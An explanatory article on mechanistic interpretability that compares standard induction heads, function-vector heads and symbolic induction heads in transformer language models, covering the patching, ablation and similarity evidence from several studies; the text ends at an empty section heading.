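# Induction heads and symbolic induction heads in language models: whether they are distinct circuits with different functions

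## Induction heads, function vectors and the tools for studying them

A large language model predicts text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Almost all current models are transformers, neural networks that pass every token through a stack of layers. Given a few examples of a task in the prompt, these models will often do the task on a new case, without any change to their weights (the numbers set during training). For example, given the prompt "sea: mer, dog: chien, bread:", a capable model can continue with "pain", French for "bread". Researchers call this ability in-context learning, and the models' designers did not build it in by hand.

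Induction heads are components of transformers that complete repeated sequences. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley". Anthropic researchers described these heads in 2021 and proposed in 2022 that they account for most in-context learning. Later work found heads that seem to carry more abstract information than a copied word. Some carry a representation of the whole task, such as "give the opposite". Others, called symbolic induction heads, seem to continue a pattern of roles ("first item, second item, first item") regardless of which words fill them. These could be a type of induction head, as the name suggests, or a different circuit with a different function.

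The question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "circuit" to mean a set of a model's components, and the connections between them, that jointly contribute to some behaviour.

### Where a head reads and what it writes

A transformer has a vector at each token position, called the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token, and each layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and components in earlier layers influence later ones by adding to it. Feed-forward networks (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) transform the vector at each position separately. Attention heads move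 information between positions, and each layer has multiple heads working in parallel.

A head performs two operations. The first settles where to read. The head turns the vector at the current position *t* into a query and the vector at each available position *s* into a key, and it compares them:

$$A_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad q_t = W_Q h_t, \quad k_s = W_K h_s$$

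Here $h_t$ is the residual stream at position *t*, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's learned matrices, and *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax turns the raw match scores into attention weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. In a model that predicts the next token, *s* can only be the current position or an earlier one.

The second operation settles what to write. The head turns the vector at each position into a value, averages the values by their attention weights, and multiplies the result by an output matrix before adding it to the stream at the current position:

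$$\mathrm{output}_t = W_O \sum_s A_{t,s}\, W_V h_s$$

Elhage and colleagues stress that the two operations are separable. The query and key matrices determine where a head takes information from, and the value and output matrices determine what it writes as a result. A head can therefore attend to a word and write something else, such as the word's French translation or a signal that the task is translation, so two heads with the same attention pattern may have quite different functions.

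### The induction circuit

In the sequence A B C A, where each letter stands for any token, the next token should be B if the text is repeating. A single layer of standard attention has trouble predicting this. The head at the second A should attend to B because B followed the first A, but the initial vector at B contains no information about the token before it.

Two heads in successive layers solve the problem. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies information about that token forward. The residual stream at B then encodes both B itself and the fact that A came before it. In the later layer, the induction head at the second A produces a query that matches positions preceded by A. The key at B matches best, so the head attends to B. Its value and output matrices then copy B, which raises the score of B as the next token.

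The induction head barely uses the identity of B to decide where to attend. It matches on the information that the previous-token head wrote, so the circuit works even for pairs of tokens that never appeared next to each other in the training data. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that this makes it an algorithm rather than a stored table of common word pairs.

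In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second mechanism for the same behaviour. At the second A, the earlier head attends back to the first A and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. More elaborate versions match on several preceding tokens instead of one.

### Two definitions of an induction head

The term "induction head" has come to have two meanings because several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. By the mechanistic definition, an induction head is the second head in the two-head circuit. The evidence for that circuit comes from two-layer attention-only models, where researchers could read the algorithm off the weights. This was much harder in models with MLPs, and Olsson and colleagues wrote that they could not yet do it.

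For larger models they therefore defined induction heads by behaviour, which they tested on a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and its output raises the score of the token it attends to (copying). Because the tokens are random, only the repetition helps to predict them, not grammar, topic or familiar phrases.

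Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, turn the attention half of this test into a number. They draw 50 random tokens, $r_1$ to $r_{50}$, and repeat them as $r'_1$ to $r'_{50}$. The induction score of a head *a* is

$$S_I(a, r) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{r'_i \rightarrow r_{i+1}}$$

where each term is the attention that the head pays, from the second copy of a token, to the token that came after the first copy. They average over 1,000 such sequences and divide by the total attention, so that the score runs from 0 to 1. A head that always attended to the right place would score 1. One that spread its attention evenly over everything before it would score a little over 0.01.

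The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends, and a head can score highly without doing much copying. Olsson and colleagues examined one head in a 13-billion-parameter model that scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. On ordinary text, this head helped with translation. The evidence for calling a head in a large model an "induction head" is usually its attention pattern on random tokens. That pattern does not establish that a previous-token head feeds it, and it is weak evidence of what the head does on natural text.

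### The 2022 hypothesis and two measures of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are the mechanism behind most in-context learning in transformers of any size. Testing such a claim requires a measure of in-context learning, and researchers use two.

Few-shot accuracy, the more familiar measure, is the share of new cases a model gets right when each prompt gives a handful of worked examples before the new case. Yin and Steinhardt use ten example pairs per prompt. If the task is to give opposites and the model completes 80 of 100 such prompts correctly, its few-shot accuracy on that task is 80%.

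The other measure, the token-loss difference, doesn't require a task. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to that token. Loss falls later in a text because the model has more context to use. The measure is the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts. (Olsson and colleagues subtracted in the opposite order, which only changes the sign.) A model with an average loss of 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500 has a difference of 0.4 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The probability it assigns to the correct token is then about 1.5 times as high at token 500 as at token 50, as a geometric average.

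Olsson and colleagues chose the second measure because it is general and does not depend on anyone's selection of tasks, though they granted that it does not isolate particular behaviours. Much of what it captures may be plain repetition. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, once induction heads had formed, their models became much better at predicting "leys" after "Durs", but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley". They expected the two measures to correlate on average. Yin and Steinhardt dispute this and attribute much of the later disagreement about induction heads to the choice of measure.

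In 2022, Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and induction heads appeared in the same window. When they changed the architecture so that the heads could form sooner, the jump also came sooner. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the difference. They had no such experiments for their full-scale models, so they described their evidence as causal for small models and correlational for large ones. The alternative explanation that worried them most was that other circuits built from several heads might form in the same window and account for part of the jump.

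A literal copying rule cannot explain much of what people call in-context learning. Given the prompt "hot: cold, up: down, big:", an induction head at the last colon would attend to the words that followed the earlier colons and promote "cold" or "down". The right answer, "small", appears nowhere in the prompt. Besides the literal rule, A B … A → B, Olsson and colleagues therefore also suggested a "fuzzy" form, A\* B\* … A → B, in which the earlier pair only resembles the present one. The resemblance is between the model's internal representations, not the words.

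Olsson and colleagues gave a few examples. While the model was producing a German sentence, the translation head attended to the words in the English and French versions that would come next in meaning, skipping back and forth where the word order differed. Another head handled lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", in which the digit depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. From the colon of a new line, it put about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier positions, which were in lines of the same category. Both heads also passed the test on random tokens, and Olsson and colleagues suggested two possible explanations for this overlap. The heads may run one general matching procedure that includes literal copying as a special case. Or they may copy literally when they read raw tokens and act more abstractly when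 they read those tokens as processed by earlier layers. The researchers claimed only that the examples made the broad hypothesis plausible.

The line between copying and abstraction was therefore blurred from the start. Nelson Elhage, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine (2022) that an induction head was doing something "that looks a little more like abstract reasoning" than memorisation.

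### Function vectors

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) gave a second account of in-context learning. Its first experiment used GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. The researchers gave the model many prompts made of antonym pairs, recorded the residual stream at the last token in layer 12, and averaged the resulting vectors. When they added this average to the stream while the model processed a single word with no examples, the model produced the word's opposite 24.3% of the time. The averaged vector evidently contained a representation of "antonym" that did not depend on the particular pairs.

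To find where this came from, they tested the heads one by one. For each task *t* they first computed a head's average output over many good prompts, $\bar{a}^t$. Next they took prompts for the same task and shuffled the answers, so that "hot" might stand beside "down" and "up" beside "cold". The words are still there, but the examples no longer demonstrate the relation, and the model gives the right answer less often. Then they ran the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$ while replacing the output of that one head with its average from the good prompts. The head's function vector score, or FV score, is the gain in the probability of the right answer *y*:

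$$S_{FV}(a \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

The first term is the probability with the replacement, and the second is the probability without it. If the model gives "small" a probability of 0.05 after a shuffled prompt ending in "big:", and replacing one head's output raises it to 0.12, the head's score on that prompt is 0.07. Todd and colleagues call a head's average score over prompts and tasks its average indirect effect, and the heads that rank high on this measure are FV heads.

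Todd and colleagues kept the ten highest-scoring of GPT-J's 448 heads. The sum of those ten heads' average outputs on a task is the function vector for that task. They added this vector about a third of the way up the model and measured accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and French translation.

| Model and prompt | Without the function vector | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
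| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures slightly overstate how well the method works, since the test included only words on which the model succeeds when given ten proper examples. They measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The vector also worked in running text. After the words *The word "x", means*, GPT-J gave an antonym of the inserted word 1.5% of the time on its own and 55.2% with the antonym vector. The vector had little effect when Todd and colleagues added it in late layers. They infer that it triggers a computation in later layers rather than containing the answer itself, so enough layers must remain to carry out that computation.

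Hendel and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, reached a similar result at about the same time. Their method uses the whole hidden state at the prompt's last token and does not identify which heads contributed to it. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a criterion for when such a vector exists. Inserting it into a prompt without examples should bring performance close to the level reached with examples, and above the level reached with neither the examples nor the vector. According to *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), how the model assembles the vector is still poorly understood.

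This appears to be a different mechanism from induction, since an induction head copies a token from the context, whereas an FV head carries a description of the task. But the FV heads of GPT-J attend mainly to the answers in the example pairs, the same tokens an induction head would attend to in that prompt. Todd and colleagues noticed this resemblance, checked the heads on other texts with repeated tokens, and found that some of them, though not all, showed the induction pattern there too.

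### What patching and ablation can show

The replacement step in the FV score is an instance of activation patching. In general, a researcher runs the model on one input, swaps the output of some component for a vector from elsewhere, lets the rest of the computation go on as usual, and records how the answer changes. Ablation disables a component instead. Its output becomes zero, or else the average of what it writes over many inputs. Barez and colleagues put both under one formula, in which the effect of a component *S* on an input *x* is the difference that the replacement makes to some measure *M* of performance:

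$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]}))$$

The two methods nonetheless test different things. Patching a head's output from a good prompt into a bad one shows that the head can change the answer. It does not show that the model normally relies on that head, because other heads may supply the same information. It also does not show that the head is sufficient on its own. By Barez and colleagues' definition of sufficiency, the behaviour would have to persist when everything outside the supposed circuit is corrupted.

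Ablating a head tests whether the model's answer depends on it. If accuracy collapses, the model was using the head for something. Little or no change is harder to interpret, because another head may do similar work, and the normalisation step before the model's final output can further mask the loss by rescaling what remains. Olsson and colleagues gave this as a reason for caution about their own ablations.

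Setting a head's output to zero can also give a different result from replacing it with its average. Suppose a head adds roughly the same vector to the stream on every input, plus a small part that varies with the prompt, and later layers have adapted to the constant part. Setting the output to zero removes both parts, and the model may then fail because its later layers receive vectors unlike any in training. Replacing the output with its average removes only the varying part. Yin and Steinhardt use the average for this reason and report that their findings hold under the other methods too.

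Another limitation of ablation is that it removes everything a head does. If a head both copies repeated tokens and carries task information, disabling it damages both functions, so we can't tell from a fall in few-shot accuracy which one the model needed. This is a practical problem for induction heads, because heads that score high on the test for one function tend to score fairly high on the test for the other.

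### Three labels

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) added the third label, symbolic induction head, for heads that appear to carry out induction over abstract roles instead of particular tokens. Researchers identify induction heads by where they attend on repeated random tokens, FV heads by how their output affects a prompt with shuffled answers, and symbolic induction heads by what happens when they are patched between prompts that follow different abstract patterns. One head could pass all three tests. The labels might pick out three kinds of head, symbolic induction heads might be FV heads that a different experiment has found again, or all of them might lie along a single range from literal to abstract matching, as the fuzzy induction of 2022 would suggest. It remains open how many kinds of head there are and whether the model uses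 them for different things.

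## How symbolic induction heads were identified

The evidence for symbolic induction heads comes from a task that literal copying cannot solve. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models short patterns of random tokens with the last token missing. One of their prompts runs:

```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
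ks ^ ixe ^
```

The right continuation is "ks", because under the ABA rule the third token of each line repeats the first. Under the other rule, ABB, the third token repeats the second, and the last line would continue with "ixe". Each line has new tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, so knowing which words usually go together does not help. In a 1999 study of seven-month-old infants, Gary Marcus and colleagues used identity rules of this kind to argue that human cognition includes mechanisms for processing symbols. Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, got 95% of the patterns right after two examples.

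Because the prompt ends in a caret, a standard induction head would attend to the tokens that followed the earlier carets, which are "ilege", "iac", "yi", "ptest" and "ixe". The answer, "ks", follows a line break and is not among them. To predict "ks", the model has to use the pattern that the lines share.

### The proposed three stages

Yang and colleagues proposed that the model does this in three steps, each carried out by a different set of attention heads. The first step turns tokens into roles. At the second "iac", a symbol abstraction head in an early layer compares the token with the others in its line and finds a match in first place. It then writes the position of the match into the residual stream, whereas an ordinary copying head would write "iac" itself. The position amounts to a label meaning "same as the first item", which Yang and colleagues call an abstract variable, in this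 case A. On the second line, the head gives "ptest" the same label, although the tokens are new. In an ABB line, the match would be in second place and the label would be B.

In the second step, a symbolic induction head in the middle layers attends from the last caret to the third items of the two complete lines. It reads the label A at both and writes A as the prediction for the next item, so the residual stream now contains the role of the answer but not the answer itself.

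In the last step, a retrieval head in a late layer turns the role back into a token. It uses the predicted A to search the unfinished line, attends to "ks", and raises that token's score. (Other researchers use "retrieval head" for heads that fetch facts from long documents.) Yang and colleagues compare the variable to a pointer in a computer program, which gives a value's location rather than the value itself.

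In this scheme, A can lead to "ks" only if the model has already tied that role to that token in the last line. Yang and colleagues assume that it has, relying on earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt, who found that models link an entity to its attribute by adding a shared vector, a "binding ID", to both.

The Abstractor, a variant of the transformer, inspired the first step. It has a built-in form of attention that passes on the relations between tokens but not the tokens themselves. An ordinary transformer has no such restriction, so if some of its heads behave this way, they learned to in training.

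### Telling roles from tokens by patching

A head that changes the model's answer might carry either the answer's role or the answer itself. To tell these apart, Yang and colleagues patched activations using two kinds of prompt pair. The table omits the carets and marks line breaks with a slash.

| Pair | Prompt that receives the patch | Prompt that supplies it | Expected answer after the patch |
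|---|---|---|---|
| Different rules, same answer | iac ilege iac / ptest yi ptest / ks ixe (answer: ks) | ilege iac iac / yi ptest ptest / ixe ks (answer: ks) | ixe |
| Same rule, last two tokens swapped | iac ilege iac / ptest yi ptest / ks ixe (answer: ks) | iac ilege iac / ptest yi ptest / ixe ks (answer: ixe) | ixe |

Both prompts in the first pair have the answer "ks", but "ks" has the role A in one and B in the other. A head that carries the literal answer outputs "ks" in both, so moving its output from one prompt to the other should change nothing. If a head carries the role instead, moving its output from the second prompt to the first would replace A with B. The model should then choose the B of the unfinished line, "ixe", which is wrong for both prompts. It is hard to see how a head that passes on the literal answer could produce that result.

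In the second pair, both prompts follow the ABA rule, so the answer's role is A in both. Patching a head that carries only the role should therefore have no effect, while patching a head that carries the token should switch the answer from "ks" to "ixe". Yang and colleagues call this a double dissociation because patching each kind of head should have an effect in one pair but not the other.

They measured the effect with a causal mediation score. It uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities:

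$$s = \big(f(c_1^*)[y^*] - f(c_1^*)[y]\big) - \big(f(c_1)[y^*] - f(c_1)[y]\big)$$

Here $c_1$ is the receiving prompt, and $c_1^*$ is the same prompt with the patch. The original correct answer is *y*, and *y\** is the answer expected if the patch works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unpatched model gives "ks" a logit of 12.0 and "ixe" a logit of 9.0, and that the patch changes these to 11.6 and 9.4. The score is (9.4 − 11.6) − (9.0 − 12.0) = 0.8. The odds of "ixe" against "ks" have risen from about 1:20 to about 1:9, but the model would still answer "ks". So a head can have a clearly positive score even if it can't change the answer alone. In Llama-3.1 70B, the strongest single heads scored roughly 0.5 on the symbol abstraction test and 1 on the symbolic induction test.

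Yang and colleagues began by patching whole layers, replacing all the attention and MLP output at one position at a time. With the first kind of pair, patches had an effect at the third items of the examples in early layers and at the final caret in middle layers. With the second kind, they had an effect at the final caret in later layers. The three-step account predicts this order.

The researchers then patched the model's 5,120 heads one by one, averaging over 200 prompts for each test. Because some of so many heads would score well by chance, they shuffled the patched and unpatched results 5,000 times and set a threshold that the highest-scoring head exceeded in fewer than 5% of the shuffles. A small share of the heads passed. A head's score on one of the three tests was largely unrelated to its scores on the other two.

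A head counts as a symbolic induction head if replacing its output at the final position with its output from a prompt with the other rule shifts the model's answer. As with standard induction heads in large models, the label depends on a behavioural test. Yang and colleagues did not trace a connection from particular symbol abstraction heads to particular symbolic induction heads, whereas Elhage and colleagues had traced the connection in the two-head circuit in small models.

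### Where the heads attend and what they write

The attention patterns fit this account. Yang and colleagues averaged them over 1,378 prompts for each rule, all of which the model had answered correctly. Symbol abstraction heads attended from the third item of an example to the first item under ABA and to the second under ABB. Symbolic induction heads attended from the final caret to the third items of both examples. Retrieval heads attended from the same caret to the token that would be the answer, which was the first item of the unfinished line under ABA and the second under ABB. The patterns for symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads were sharper for the second example than for the first, as expected if these heads benefit from an earlier example of the rule.

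This evidence is weaker than it looks for symbolic induction heads. The third item of each line follows a caret, and the final position is also a caret, so a standard induction head would attend to those items too, among other tokens. A symbolic induction head should differ by writing a role rather than a token, but attention weights do not show what a head writes.

To examine what the heads represent, Yang and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. They built prompts in which the same token sometimes has the role A and sometimes B, recorded the vectors that the heads produce, and computed how similar each pair of vectors is. A head that represents roles should produce similar vectors for prompts with the same role, even when their tokens differ, while a head that represents tokens should produce similar vectors for prompts with the same token. The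 table shows how strongly the observed similarities correlate with each prediction, first for roles and then for tokens.

| Head type | Outputs | Values | Keys | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 / 0.24 | 0.67 / 0.17 | 0.62 / 0.22 | 0.30 / 0.41 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 / 0.03 | 0.69 / 0.19 | separate test | separate test |
| Retrieval | 0.11 / 0.35 | 0.07 / 0.55 | 0.50 / 0.23 | 0.57 / 0.06 |

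As proposed, symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads output vectors that mostly follow roles, while retrieval heads output vectors that mostly follow tokens. Retrieval heads also have queries that follow roles and values that follow tokens, as expected if they look up a token by its role. The keys of symbol abstraction heads match the original hypothesis less closely. They were supposed to represent the input tokens but correlate better with roles, and Yang and colleagues describe them as a mixture of the two.

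The queries and keys of a symbolic induction head determine which earlier items it reads from, and they could do this in two ways. The head could apply the standard induction rule to variables instead of tokens, attending to positions where the preceding variable matches the current one. Or it could attend to the same position in earlier lines, so that a head about to predict a third item attends to earlier third items. Both methods predict the same similarities under ABA and ABB, so Yang and colleagues used the four-item patterns AABA, ABCB and ABCC, for which the predictions differ. Position in the line fitted better, with correlations of 0.63 for queries and 0.73 for keys, against 0.33 and 0.29 for the preceding variable.

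This result suggests that a symbolic induction head finds its target mainly by position, while a standard induction head finds its target by matching earlier content. Yang and colleagues use "induction" broadly, for any prediction from the sequences seen so far in the prompt, so the shared name doesn't mean that the two heads do the same thing, one with words and the other with symbols.

Yang and colleagues' similarity plots showed that the outputs of both symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads retain some information about the specific tokens in the prompt. An output vector can still represent the role separately, in directions other than those that carry the tokens. The researchers tested for this with a linear decoder, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of the vector's entries. They trained it on 200 prompts for each rule and tested it on 200 others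 with no tokens in common. It was right 98.6% of the time for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% for symbolic induction heads, where guessing would give 50%.

A decoder can therefore read a signal that does not depend on the tokens. This does not show that later layers read the same signal, but comparing the model's correct and wrong answers gives some reason to think that it matters. The outputs of symbolic induction heads correlated with the pattern for roles at 0.63 when the model answered correctly and at 0.49 when it answered wrongly. For symbol abstraction heads, the gap was smaller, at 0.52 against 0.47.

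This signal could represent either the role of the next item or the rule. The third item has the role A in every ABA line and the role B in every ABB line, so a head that writes "the next item is A" and a head that writes "the rule is ABA" would give the same results in the patching tests, in the output similarity comparisons, and with the decoder. Yang and colleagues describe the decoder as predicting the rule in one place and the variable in another, and both descriptions are correct for this task.

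Whether a head's output encodes the predicted role or the rule matters because a vector that encodes the rule describes the task, much like a function vector. Longer patterns such as AABA could distinguish the two possibilities. The predicted role in AABA changes from one item to the next while the rule stays the same, so a head that predicts roles should change its output between items and a head that encodes the rule should not. Yang and colleagues used such patterns only for the keys and queries.

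### Removing the heads

To test whether the model depends on these heads, Yang and colleagues ranked all the heads by their score on one of the three tests and ablated them cumulatively, starting from the top. They measured the probability of the right answer on 40 prompts not used for the ranking. They also ran two controls. In one, they replaced each head on the list with the lowest-scoring head in the same layer. In the other, they ablated heads at random and repeated the procedure ten times.

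For each of the three types of head, the probability of the right answer fell quickly to zero as the top-ranked heads were removed. In both controls, it fell to zero only after almost all the heads were removed. The same-layer control is useful because removing heads from some layers may do more damage than removing them from others, regardless of which heads are chosen. The random control rules out the possibility that removing any large set of heads would have had the same effect.

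### Other models

Yang and colleagues repeated the patching in 12 more open models, for a total of 13 in four families. With ten examples in the prompt, all the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, which range from 2 to 72 billion parameters, were close to perfect on the identity rule task. In each of these models, some heads passed each test, with symbol abstraction heads in earlier layers, symbolic induction heads after them and retrieval heads last.

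GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, was the exception. All four sizes tested, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, did poorly on the task and had very few symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB. Yang and colleagues take this as further evidence that the mechanism and the ability occur together, and they suggest that the mechanism may appear only above a certain scale of model or training data. Parameter count is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the largest GPT-2 is not much smaller than the smallest Gemma-2.

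All four sizes of GPT-2 had heads that passed the test for symbolic induction with sizeable scores. This is puzzling, because if these heads work on variables that symbol abstraction heads supply, they should have had almost nothing to work on in GPT-2. The abstraction heads may have been too weak or too scattered for the test to detect. Alternatively, a head may be able to pass the symbolic induction test using information about the rule that reached it by another route. Patching a head's output would not reveal this, because it measures what the head contributes and not where its input came from.

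Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, independently repeated the analysis in Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B and varied the number of examples. The three types of head were detectable after a single example, when Gemma got only 17% of ABA patterns right. As the number of examples rose to ten, the scores of the top heads in Gemma rose by as much as eightfold, and mostly the same heads remained at the top. Qwen's results were noisier, and its top rankings changed more. Finding the same arrangement in other models makes it unlikely to be a quirk of Llama-3.1 70B, but both studies used the same method, so any flaw in it would affect both.

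### Letter strings and verbal analogies

Because copying one of two tokens is a very simple kind of reasoning, Yang and colleagues also applied their patching tests to two harder tasks in Llama-3.1 70B. The first task uses letter strings and two rules. The successor rule moves the last letter one step forward in the alphabet, so "i j k" becomes "i j l". The predecessor rule moves the first letter one step back, so "j k l" becomes "i k l". The two results share their first and third letters, so the researchers could hold those letters fixed while they changed the rule. After two examples, the model got 99.2% of the successor problems and 82.0% of the predecessor problems fully right.

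The second task uses pairs of synonyms or antonyms. For example, "idle" is the answer to "lazy" in a synonym prompt and to "energetic" in an antonym prompt. Because a word has many acceptable synonyms, the researchers counted the model as correct if it preferred the expected answer to the word that the opposite relation would give. The model was right on 77.0% of synonym problems and 88.4% of antonym problems, compared with 50% for guessing.

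In both tasks, some heads passed each of the three tests, again in early, middle and late layers. Retrieval can't be the last step here, because the answer often does not appear in the prompt. In the letter-string task, the MLPs had most of their effect after the retrieval heads. Yang and colleagues infer that the model first fetches the matching letter from the unfinished problem, and the MLPs then move it forward or back in the alphabet.

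Different heads could produce the same order of stages, so Yang and colleagues checked whether the same heads were involved by correlating the heads' scores for the two rules within each task.

| Head type | Identity rules (ABA and ABB) | Letter strings (successor and predecessor) | Verbal analogies (synonym and antonym) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.54 | 0.57 | −0.63 |
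| Retrieval | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

For identity rules and letter strings, a head that was important for one rule tended to be important for the other. For verbal analogies, the correlation for symbolic induction heads was strongly negative, so a head that pushed the model towards the synonym relation tended to score low, or below zero, when the researchers tested it with antonyms. This is hard to reconcile with a common set of heads that predicts whatever variable the examples require. It fits better with heads specialised for particular relations, and Yang and colleagues describe some specialisation.

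The overlap across tasks was modest. Symbolic induction scores correlated at 0.34 to 0.42 between tasks. Symbol abstraction scores correlated at 0.20 between identity rules and letter strings, and at only 0.08 in comparisons involving verbal analogies. Wessel found a similar pattern in Gemma 2-2B, where the same symbolic induction head and the same retrieval head ranked highest on both identity rules and letter strings, but the top symbol abstraction heads differed.

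Some of this may come from using the word "variable" too broadly. In the identity rule task, A and B are roles that different tokens fill, but synonym problems have no such roles. The two synonymப prompts differ in the relation between the words, so a head that carries "synonym" passes the test for symbolic induction. Todd and colleagues had used antonym prompts to find function vectors, which carry this kind of information. Yang and colleagues report that, on identity rules, symbolic induction scores correlate closely with function vector (FV) scores and barely with induction scores.

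### Are the heads necessary and sufficient?

Yang and colleagues conclude that all three types of head are necessary and sufficient for the identity rule task. They call the heads sufficient because changing the heads' outputs changes the answer in the predicted way, which is a weaker standard than Barez and colleagues' definition of sufficiency. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a model of proteins, tested for the stricter kind by disabling every component except the proposed circuit. Yang and colleagues did not run such a test. By their own account, the three types of head could hardly pass it alone, because something else has to bind each role to its token.

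According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying activations from a prompt where the model succeeds into one where it fails tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. In Yang and colleagues' main test, both prompts are intact and differ only in their rule. Patching between them therefore shows that a head carries information about the rule that later layers use, but not how much of the model's success the heads account for.

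Wessel's experiments come closer to that. She took the heads' outputs from a prompt with ten examples and patched them into a prompt with one, where the models often fail. As a control, she patched the same number of other heads, chosen at random. In another control, the ten examples followed the same rule as the receiving prompt but shared no tokens with it, so any benefit had to come from information about the rule. The table gives the accuracy on ABA patterns.

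| Patch into a prompt with one example | Gemma 2-2B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen 3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 59.5% | 27.0% |
| Random other heads | 9.0% | 66.5% | 30.0% |
| Symbolic induction heads, different tokens | 54.0% | 83.0% | 56.0% |
| Symbolic induction heads, same tokens | 70.5% | 83.0% | 82.5% |
| All three types, same tokens | 87.5% | 94.5% | 95.5% |

The symbolic induction heads alone restore much of the missing accuracy, even when the two prompts have no tokens in common. In Llama, changing the tokens makes no difference. In Gemma about 69% of the gain remains, and in Qwen about 52%, so in those models the heads also appear to carry some information about the particular tokens. Wessel also patched the symbolic induction and retrieval heads into prompts with no examples. In Gemma this raised accuracy on ABA from 1% to 56%. Given the same unfinished line, the model produced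 the line's first or second token depending on which rule the patch came from.

This is good evidence that the heads are enough to restore most of the behaviour in an otherwise working model. Even with all three types patched, Gemma stayed below the 99% it reaches with ten real examples. Wessel suggests that the method misses components that both rules need, because comparing two rules reveals only what differs between them. If so, the heads are only the part of the circuit that separates ABA from ABB.

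The evidence for necessity has a different weakness, which is that Yang and colleagues chose the heads for their effect on the identity rule task and then measured the damage on the same task. They used new prompts, so the ranking does hold for new tokens. But they did not test the ablated model on other tasks. If it had also lost the ability to translate a word from examples, or to continue ordinary text, the heads would be important for something more general than induction over symbols. The controls ablated low-scoring heads and random heads, not standard induction heads, so the results do not rule out a similar collapse after the removal of standard induction heads.

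*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument that ablation can push a model out of its normal range whether activations are replaced with averages or with zeros. The random control partly addresses this concern, since removing the same number of random heads did much less harm. Heads that one model needs may still be unnecessary for the task. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, found that small models trained only on these patterns solved them without symbolic induction heads.

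According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), evidence for a circuit is strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. With Wessel's results added, the evidence from the identity rule task meets all of these conditions except the one about a replacement circuit. Yang and colleagues report patching but no ablations for the letter strings and verbal analogies, so any claim that the circuit is necessary applies only to the identity rule task.

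How abstract the variables are also depends on what a researcher varies. Yang and colleagues changed the tokens but kept one layout, with carets between the items and a line break after each example. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, varied the layout instead and used relations between words, such as antonyms. Function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice prompts for the same relation. In Llama-3.1 70B, none of the 20 heads with the largest causal effect were among the 20 heads whose outputs best followed the relation across layouts. Nobody has reported the same comparison for identity rules, so a head that treats "iac" and "ptest" alike might still treat the same pattern differently in a multiple-choice question. Yang and colleagues leave open whether models carry out symbolic processes exactly or only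 approximate them.

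## Whether the same heads score high on both tests

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads also match abstractly, so symbolic induction heads could be standard induction heads observed on a harder prompt. One way to check is to score every head in a model on both tests and see whether the same heads score highest. Two groups made such comparisons in 2025. Yang and colleagues compared symbolic induction heads with both induction heads and FV heads in one large model. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with FV heads in twelve smaller models.

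### Three scores for each head in Llama-3.1 70B

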